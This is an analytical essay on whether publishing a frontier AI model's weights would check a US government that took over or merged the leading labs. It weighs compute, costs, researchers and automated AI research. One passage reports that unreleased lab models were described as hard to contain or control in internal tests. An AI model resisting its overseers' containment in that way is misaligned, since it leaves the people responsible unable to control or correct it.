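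Something like this happened with open weights. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its V3 base model in December 2024, and Epoch scores it at 133. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to teach the same base model to reason. The May 2025 version of the resulting model, R1, scores 142, a gain of 9 points without a new pretraining run. DeepSeek also fine-tuned older open models from Meta and Alibaba, without those companies' involvement, on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1, and the models became much better at mathematics.

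The next published model may have less room for easy gains. V3 had received almost no training of this kind, whereas a leading lab's model in late 2026 would already have had a great deal. The merged lab could also continue to train its own copy, with better data and more staff. Later training would therefore keep the published model the best open one for longer, but would do less to close the gap with the merged lab. Another discovery as large as step-by-step reasoning would change this, since outsiders could apply it to a strong model they already had.

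### Which model the lab publishes

Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than those they sold. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own measurements show that an unreleased model predicts text noticeably better than GPT-6.2, the company's latest public release. Epoch's index leaves out unreleased models, which is another reason it may understate the gap.

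A company that published the weights of its best public model would therefore give away something it had already surpassed. In the toy example, the merged lab and the published model both started at zero. If the lab's internal model is four months ahead, the merged lab starts at four, and the gap after a year is 12.4 months of progress instead of 8.4. The government would also get the internal model when it took over the company, so it would still have a frontier model that no one else had.

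To avoid this, the company would have to publish the internal model. Outsiders would then start level with the merged lab and much further ahead of other open developers. But the same Axios report described these models as hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. A single employee also might not have access to them.

### What a month of lag is worth

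A four-month lag matters more when the frontier is moving fast. In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist released evidence that progress had sped up sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A developer four months behind OpenAI would have had a loss about 0.007 higher at the old rate, compared with 0.052 higher at the new one. OpenAI would previously have needed more than two years to reduce its loss by 0.052.

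A month of lag does not necessarily represent seven times as much capability now as it did before. Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss depends only on pretraining, so it misses everything that later training adds. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different abilities. Broad capability scores also have not jumped the way loss has. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a METR note of December 5 hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they make use of producing many tokens.

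Capability scores point to a smaller speed-up that began earlier. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which improve about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration; it allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that has continued into late 2026, looks at each company separately. OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, each lab sped up once, at different times, and the frontier is moving about twice as fast as before, not four times.

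A doubling in the pace of frontier progress would still matter, because a four-month-old published model would then be as far behind as an eight-month-old model once was. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the gap in months stays constant.

How long OpenAI's faster pretraining will last is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep fall in loss might therefore reflect accumulated research, and progress would slow again once that was used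 up. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim certainty.

If the faster pace continues, a published model would fall behind the merged lab's models sooner than the figures from early 2026 suggest. If the jump happened only once, a model published after it would give outsiders the result of two years of pretraining work, which they could train further. Open developers might take a long time to match that model independently. AISI warns that its four-to-seven-month estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

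## What compute can be seized and what weights can do without it

A government can do little about copies of a published model, but it can occupy a data centre or order its owner to turn customers away. After a takeover, what the public could still do with the model would depend on how many chips are needed to run it or to train a successor, and how many of those chips the government can seize or restrict.

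### Why a state can hold compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than other ingredients of AI. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so they are hard to hide. Chips are physical, so their owner can keep them from others, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few companies dominate key steps in making chips, including design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The paper argues that a government that controls compute can influence who builds AI systems, which ones they build, and when. It is about governing AI in general, but anyone trying to consolidate AI labs would want the same power.

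Outsiders can already find large AI data centres. Epoch AI uses satellite imagery and permits to estimate the power, computing capacity and cost of the world's biggest. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, partly by modelling the power the site's cooling equipment can handle. If a research organisation can do this from abroad, the US government should easily find the large sites on its own territory.

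America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). No government could easily buy that much computing, but it can direct the use of data centres without owning them. jhallard suggests that officials might start by pressing chip suppliers to change delivery schedules, or grid operators to favor compliant labs. They could then seize gas turbines, cooling towers or a whole working data centre. New chip orders take months or years to fill, but a government could reassign an existing site within weeks if the lab receiving it could get it running.

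### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter of the total, equal in computing capacity to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022. That implies about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, or about a million, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions.

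The labs own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 to 2.5 million. Together the five labs used around 6 million, or about 30 percent of the world's AI compute.

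A government that took over only OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore get contracts to rent chips. To control the chips themselves, it would also have to give orders to the companies that own them, mostly large American firms with their own government contracts. The Defense Production Act's power to allocate facilities and services, if still in force, seems to suit data-centre capacity better than model weights.

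The United States hosted about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The study also notes that location does not determine who owns a machine or who can use it, since many are available through the cloud. Washington can, for example, give orders to an American company that owns a data centre in Ireland. The American share has probably not shrunk since March 2025. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports that 15 of the 20 leading locations for the largest cloud companies' data centres are American, and that the balance has shifted further towards the United States over the past two years.

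### Running a published frontier model

Kimi K3 is a useful example because its weights are public and several companies have measured what it takes to run them. At four bits (half a byte) each, its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is about a tenth larger because the four-bit format also stores scaling factors and Moonshot kept some parts at 16 bits. AMD (2026) worked out how to spread the model over eight of its MI355X chips, which have about 309 gigabytes of fast memory each. Each chip would hold 205 gigabytes of weights, and a million-token conversation would take another 15.

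*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, also gives eight chips as the minimum. Kimi K3 can run on eight MI355Xs or eight of Nvidia's B300s, but it needs 16 of the older B200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 an hour for each B300. In a test by OpenZeka, one machine with eight B300s produced about 1,800 tokens a second across 64 simultaneous requests, or about 28 for each request, which is faster than most people read.

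The table combines these figures with a guess that 10% of a company's staff, or 1% of a public service's users, are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment.

| Who is using it | Simultaneous requests | B300 chips | Rent if left on all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 8 | $160,000 to $210,000 |
| Company with 1,000 staff | 100 | 16 | $320,000 to $420,000 |
| Service with a million users | 10,000 | about 1,250 | $25 million to $33 million |

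A single user pays far too much because the machine is idle most of the time. Paying by the hour is cheaper, at $18 to $24 an hour, and sharing the machine is cheaper still. SemiAnalysis calculates that a busy server can process a million tokens for 10 to 14 cents, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes. A user who went through 10 million tokens a day would cost the host little more than a dollar a day. The public service in the table would cost $25 to $33 per user per year.

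These are minimum figures. OpenZeka's test used very short questions and answers, and long documents would slow the machine down. Northflank, a hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more chips for serious use, which would raise the bill to between $1.3 million and $1.7 million a year.

OpenAI's compute use provides a rough check on the estimate of 1,250 newer chips for a million users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving roughly a billion users, or about 870 H100-equivalents per million. Many of those users probably get smaller models than K3, so the estimate of 1,250 is plausible. Based on the power OpenAI reports, 870 H100-equivalents draw about one megawatt, as much as 750 American homes. The methods that detect a 170-megawatt site would probably miss an operation of this size, which would need well under a tenth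 of a percent of the world's AI chips.

A government could order the big American cloud companies not to host the published model. That would remove most of the easy places to run it, but serving a million users takes only about 1,250 B300s, so smaller or foreign hosts could take over. Serving a billion people at the same rate would take about 1.25 million B300s, comparable to the whole computing fleet of a leading lab. A state that controlled the large data centres could probably keep a published model from replacing ChatGPT, but it would struggle to stop a determined company from using it.

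Distilled models are even harder to control. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a good gaming graphics card, so running it doesn't require a data centre. Outsiders could train such a model on a published model's answers, as DeepSeek did when it used R1 to improve older open models. The smaller model would be much weaker than the original, and someone would still have to run the large model to produce the training examples.

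### Training its successor

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run on public record is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a run 100 times larger would occupy about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200-generation chips for 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4 would therefore need about 37,000 of these chips for 100 days. At the B300 rental prices, that would cost $200 million to $270 million.

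Working at the same rate, the one-person machine in the table would need nearly 1,300 years to do that much computing, and the chips that serve a million users would need about eight. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it has kept growing at that rate, a run in late 2026 would need roughly ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did, and 370,000 chips.

Developing a model also takes compute beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute, including serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

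Outsiders can still train respectable models. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a project that began at Stanford and publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, donated the computing through their foundation. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a plan to run 11 racks of 72 chips for about three months, for a total of 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 185 times as much. Marin also expected to get less than a third of the computing per chip that the Grok 4 calculation assumes, so a less experienced team might need over 100,000 chips to match Grok 4's run.

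The Marin project shows how much independent developers can depend on a few suppliers. It needed a gift from the family of the main chip company's chief executive, and a government that disliked the project could probably have stopped the gift.

Improving a published model takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Applied Compute, a company that has adapted its training software to K3, keeps the weights in the chips' memory at 16 bits each during training. For a model of K3's size, that takes about 5.6 terabytes, which three eight-chip machines could hold if the other training data structures were kept in ordinary memory. Many companies could afford to rent three such machines. Large gains in general ability would take many more chips, because the model has to attempt huge numbers of practice tasks.

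### Training over the internet

If thousands of people could train a frontier model together on scattered machines, a government would have no large data centre to seize. The main technical obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips exchange their corrections to the weights after every step, over very fast connections. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), naively training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

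The largest completed run of this kind is probably Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) explains that each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything. The participant then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, compressed to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. This cut the traffic by a factor of more than 146. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so a validator tested whether each contribution reduced the model's errors and rejected the bad ones.

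The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

The table compares recent internet runs with Marin's, which uses a conventional cluster. The compute figures for the internet runs use the standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

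| Run | Weights | Tokens | Hardware | FLOP | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 older data-centre chips | 7×10²⁰ | 760,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards | 3×10²² | 19,000 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 peers with at least 8 B200s each | 5×10²³ | About 1,000 times as much |
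| Marin (planned) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18.75 trillion | 792 chips | 2.7×10²⁴ | 185 times as much |

Orion-100B is the largest by number of weights, but its developers stopped training after two days because of the cost. Cruz presents it in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the method works at that size. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of the same chips in one data centre.

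Covenant-72B would have been fairly easy for a government to disrupt. Each participant needed a machine that costs about $50 an hour to rent, by Cruz's estimate, and few people have one at home. They also exchanged all their updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. Pluralis-8B would have been harder to stop, since it used mostly consumer cards on home connections. *Agora* (2026), which describes that run, reports that each participant held only one part of the model and nobody had all the weights. The run achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster, but it produced a much smaller model than Covenant-72B.

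Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Finding enough machines is the harder problem. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, 25 times less than was used to train Grok 4. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could perform 3×10²⁷ FLOP, but Bitcoin pays its participants. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized developers are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

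Published weights would let volunteers skip pretraining and go straight to reinforcement learning, which suits scattered machines better. Most of the work is having the model attempt problems, and a machine can do that with a slightly outdated copy of the weights. The developer Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes in this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights. But each node has to be able to run the model, which for K3 takes eight B300s. Volunteers with gaming cards would have to split the model among many homes, as Pluralis did, and send data between them for every token.

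### Developers in other countries

Chips in other countries could keep a published model useful for longer. South Korea's government backs a project to build its own foundation models, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 688 billion weights, which its developers planned to train on 512 Nvidia B200 chips in about 70 days. The US government could not easily take those chips, but it could stop Nvidia from sending more. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the capacity of a fixed stock of chips would fall by three quarters relative to the largest data centre within 14 months.

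China has far more compute and is building its own chips. Amodei argues in his July statement for Anthropic that chip controls still limit how far it can go, because more powerful models take more computing and China makes few advanced chips. He says it therefore cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American hardware. Distillation gets around part of this limit, but he says it cannot bring China level with the United States or put it ahead. He would therefore block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling.

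The hardware figures mostly support him. The Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent as many as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's computing output in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028.

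Chinese developers have some ways around this. They still prefer Western chips for training because the software for domestic ones is unreliable, but Epoch AI expects them to use domestic chips at a higher cost when they have to. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

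American policy could also raise the limit. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But both governments have obstructed such sales. Tom's Hardware reports that American regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

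Even the current limit allows a very large model. If Horinger's chips delivered 30 percent of their rated speed, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, though Huawei's chips may well fall short of that speed in practice. But Chinese companies together own the equivalent of about a million H100s, not much less than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. However, many developers share those chips and need them to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models.

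Amodei's argument is about whether China can overtake an American frontier that keeps advancing. If Washington merged the labs to move faster, chip controls would help the merged lab stay ahead of foreign open-weight developers. If it merged them to slow down, the same controls would limit those developers but not stop them, so Washington would have to tighten the controls or persuade Beijing to slow down too.

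A published American model would help foreign developers get better results from their chips. Chinese labs could start their later training from its weights, using chips that the US government cannot seize. Volunteers and small companies would get the same weights but have much less compute to improve them. An engineer who published a model to keep the US government from having too much power would therefore help Chinese AI companies more than almost anyone else outside its control.

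## Researchers, know-how and AI that does AI research

A government can keep a lab's chips by taking over the data centre, but the researchers who know how to use them can resign. If enough of those researchers left, the government would have the hardware and an ageing model, and outsiders with a published copy of that model would not fall far behind. The government's control over talent after publication therefore depends on how much of the lab's skill is in its employees' heads, and on whether the government could keep those employees working.

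### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people can't fully put into words, such as a cook's sense of when dough is ready. According to jhallard, a lot of frontier AI research depends on it. No lab has a reliable recipe for a better model. Researchers choose some training settings largely on instinct, and they must quickly judge whether an idea that worked in a small experiment will work in a large one. Some experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands, and an ordinary training run can disappoint for reasons that take careful analysis to find. Someone who has diagnosed many failed runs will probably recognise the next failure sooner, but could not pass that ability on in a document.

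Labs also have secrets that can be written down. Anthropic showed METR a large amount of internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A government that took over the company would get this information along with the weights, but people who only downloaded the weights would not.

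jhallard accepts that a state could hand one lab's datasets, training methods and design details to another lab, and could do so faster than it could move hardware. But much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, so it would stay with the people who have it. Meta is the essay's main example. It hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and when jhallard wrote in early 2026, it still had not drawn level with the top American labs. Meta may have had other problems, and one company proves little. Still, a government that assembled good researchers from several labs might not get a good team. The same example should discourage outsiders who hope to build on published weights, since Meta had far more money and chips than most of them ever will.

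### How pressure drives people out

In jhallard's invented scenario, the lab slows down before anyone resigns. After the government forces it to retrain a model, people stop working late, write to each other more formally and spend time documenting decisions to protect themselves. Retraining takes twice as long as it normally would. Then three or four senior people leave within a month. jhallard expects alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to leave first, because they have strong convictions and the retraining undoes their work. Their successors have to learn fragile systems that only the people who left understood.

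Later the government rescues the weakened company and brings in classified work. That requires security clearances, which divide the staff into those who may discuss a project and those who may not. By then the employees' shares have lost value, and people who joined for the money leave too.

Several facts about the industry make this plausible. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a surprising number of core researchers have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic began when senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety.

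Government pressure does not seem to be enough to wreck a lab. The government threatened Anthropic in February and restricted its models in June, yet METR found that the company's models had improved faster since October 2025 than before. These events are only a partial test, though. Anthropic refused the February demand, so its researchers never had to carry out a retraining they objected to, and the June order lasted less than three weeks. The dispute never reached the stage at which the resignations begin in jhallard's scenario.

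A merger of every leading American lab would also make resigning less attractive. A researcher who leaves one lab today can join another within weeks. After a merger, the alternatives would be a foreign lab, a university, a company without frontier-scale computing, or retirement. Wealthy researchers could afford any of these, but anyone who wanted to work on the strongest American models would have only one possible employer. Taking over a single lab is therefore more likely to drive researchers away than taking over every lab.

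### What an American government could do to keep them

Many researchers at American labs hold visas that depend on their work. jhallard suggests that officials could renew visas faster for staff at cooperative labs, or require clearances for some AI work and exempt preferred companies. The June order restricted Anthropic's foreign employees without changing anyone's visa. Such measures could push foreign researchers towards an approved lab, but could also persuade them to go home. jhallard thinks threatening their right to work might do more damage than seizing hardware or data.

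Secrecy rules would limit what a departing researcher could pass on. Someone who accepts a clearance takes on a lasting legal duty to protect classified information. They could quit, but could not lawfully teach a classified training method to a new employer or to volunteers improving a published model. They would still keep their general judgment about which experiments are worth running.

Guaranteeing salaries and replacing worthless shares with cash would also help, though this would matter least to researchers who are already rich. A government could use board seats to install a cooperative chief executive. But jhallard points out that new management cannot make a researcher work an 80-hour week, or do their best. A state therefore has considerable influence over where and for whom researchers work, but much less over how hard they try.

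### DeepSeek after its open releases

China has gone further. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. In March, NDTV, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development, so they could not leave the country without approval. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* adds that officials in Zhejiang province screened potential investors before they could meet management. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the travel restrictions.

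The restrictions later spread. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarises a May 2026 Bloomberg report that other companies were asking top engineers for their passports, on the grounds that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Company policy and government guidance were hard to tell apart. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that by late September some AI and chip executives needed Beijing's permission for their spouses and children to travel abroad, even briefly. It names Alibaba among the affected companies.

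Those accounts depend on unnamed insiders, but China has also issued public rules. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that since September 15 the government has been able to bar people from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security". Citizens who break technology import and export rules could face such a ban. Analysts told AFP that the terms are vague enough to give officials wide discretion.

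Having R1's weights all over the world did not protect DeepSeek. This is not a direct test of publication as a defence, because the company did not publish R1 to escape its government. R1's success may well have attracted the officials' attention, since DeepSeek's staff had shown they could do something few others could. Openness does not seem to have been the reason for the restrictions, since they later covered chip executives as well.

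Beijing let DeepSeek and Moonshot continue releasing weights in 2026 while restricting the people who made them. It apparently cared more about keeping the researchers than about keeping any one model exclusive, as one would expect from the one-generation argument. If an American company published its weights, officials might likewise pay more attention to its staff.

The restrictions did not visibly stop DeepSeek from making progress. It released an improved R1 in May 2025 and has released stronger models since. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done better without the restrictions. One likely drawback, according to Bloomberg, is that Chinese specialists with international ambitions may now leave early in their careers, before they become important enough for the state to restrict their travel. American officials would find it harder to copy the policy, because they cannot simply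 collect the passports of employees who have broken no law, and many of the labs' researchers are citizens of other countries.

### How much research AI already does

All of this depends on people doing the research, but labs now give a growing share of it to agents. These are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time. Before June, it had used less agent time than human time. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a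 person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, as Udinmwen (2026) also reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

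These figures come from real work, so they are more informative than most benchmarks. But they are hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve. Doubling the success rate also doesn't double the pace of progress. OpenAI notes that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

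METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models by interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data between August and October. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

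METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. On that guess, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR calls this judgment very uncertain, and readers cannot check it because of the redactions. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

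Google DeepMind gave a different account in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment. But on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

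The accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI counted finished tasks, and agents can finish many more of them while the rate of progress stays the same, as Google's October figures suggest. METR and Google measured the rate of progress and got different answers, but for different companies, and Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research. Kavukcuoglu's remark is harder to reconcile with his own company's October report, and he gave no measurement that would settle which is right.

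Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the companies' internal data should lower people's expectations. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that September's leading models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. Naam calculates a length of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The 80 percent threshold makes the difference look especially large, because no agent can reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks researchers give it are impossible or too vague. An agent that finishes nearly half of all three-hour tasks is very useful to a lab that can check the results, even if it is not reliable enough to run the lab.

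### How much know-how is in the weights

A model that can debug a failing training run has some of the skill that jhallard describes as tacit. According to OpenAI's September post, several of the company's teams used to hold office hours where experienced staff helped researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Knowledge that people once passed on in conversation is now partly available from a model, and anyone with the model's weights could copy it.

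However, OpenAI's agents work with the company's code, documents and records of past experiments, and with colleagues who tell them what to do next. Outsiders would have to supply all of that themselves. They would also need software to run the model efficiently, and OpenAI's agents failed three times out of four at that kind of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was easier for outsiders to run because developers of popular inference programs had prepared for its release. A lab that published in a hurry would probably give them no time to prepare.

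As of late 2026, a published frontier model would give outsiders the equivalent of many capable junior researchers, but nobody to direct them. A Chinese lab or a well-funded company already has people who can direct them, so it would benefit far more than a group of volunteers. If one of the experienced researchers who resigned after a takeover joined such a company, the model could do work that used to need a whole team. Losing a few senior people would then hurt the state more than it does today.

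The direction itself may not stay scarce for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, extrapolated from Anthropic's data, that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The last two dates are a forecast and a target, but if either is roughly right, a model published in 2028 would contain much more of the know-how than one published in 2026.

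### More copies for whoever has more chips

The merged lab would have the same model, so the outcome depends on how much faster each side becomes. In the toy example, outsiders who tripled their speed still fell further behind once the merged lab doubled its own. They would need a speed above 1.3, more than four times their original 0.3, to end the year closer to the lab than they would have without automation. METR's central estimate supports a doubling for a large lab that has plenty of chips, data and experienced staff. Nobody has measured how much the same model would speed up outsiders. It might help them more, because they start with fewer experts, or less, because they have few chips to run it on.

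Eight B300 chips running Kimi K3 can handle 64 requests at once, as noted earlier, so a group that rented 800 chips could run about 6,400 agents for $16 million to $21 million a year. A state that devoted 800,000 chips to the same model could run about 6.4 million. Both would run fewer in practice, because research agents read long files, but the state would still have a thousand times as many.

A thousand times as many agents would not do a thousand times as much useful research, since many would have similar ideas or wait for the same results. If each tenfold increase in agents doubled research output, the state would get eight times as much as the outsiders. If each tenfold increase raised it by only a quarter, the state would get about twice as much. These rates are invented, but they suggest that outsiders could stay close to the state only if additional copies of the same model added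 very little.

The need to run experiments puts outsiders at a further disadvantage. Agents can suggest ideas with little compute, but testing whether an idea improves a large model requires training runs. A group that used all its chips to run agents would have none left to test the agents' ideas. OpenAI already says that compute limits its progress and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their AIs with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public, and so can do much more even with the same models. Automation would thus make research depend less on people, who can leave, and more on chips that a state can hold.

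A government that had merged the labs to slow AI down would benefit less from this advantage, because it would be trying not to use it. It would also have to restrict chips as well as the strongest model, because researchers could switch to other models. In August, OpenAI imposed security rules on its Astra models that cut their share of computing for certain training experiments by 59 percent within a week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction. Outsiders with a published model would not face these restrictions.

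### Employees with less power to resist

jhallard's strongest argument against a takeover is that the researchers could leave, and the essay admits that automation weakens it. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. A lab in which 15 executives oversee mostly automated research is more like a defence contractor, and the government has decades of experience in managing those. It can pressure executives with board seats, regulation, personal liability and the threat of replacement, none of which works well on hundreds of researchers who have other job offers. jhallard therefore thinks the likeliest outcome over the long run may be that the government simply waits until the labs no longer depend on people who could walk out.

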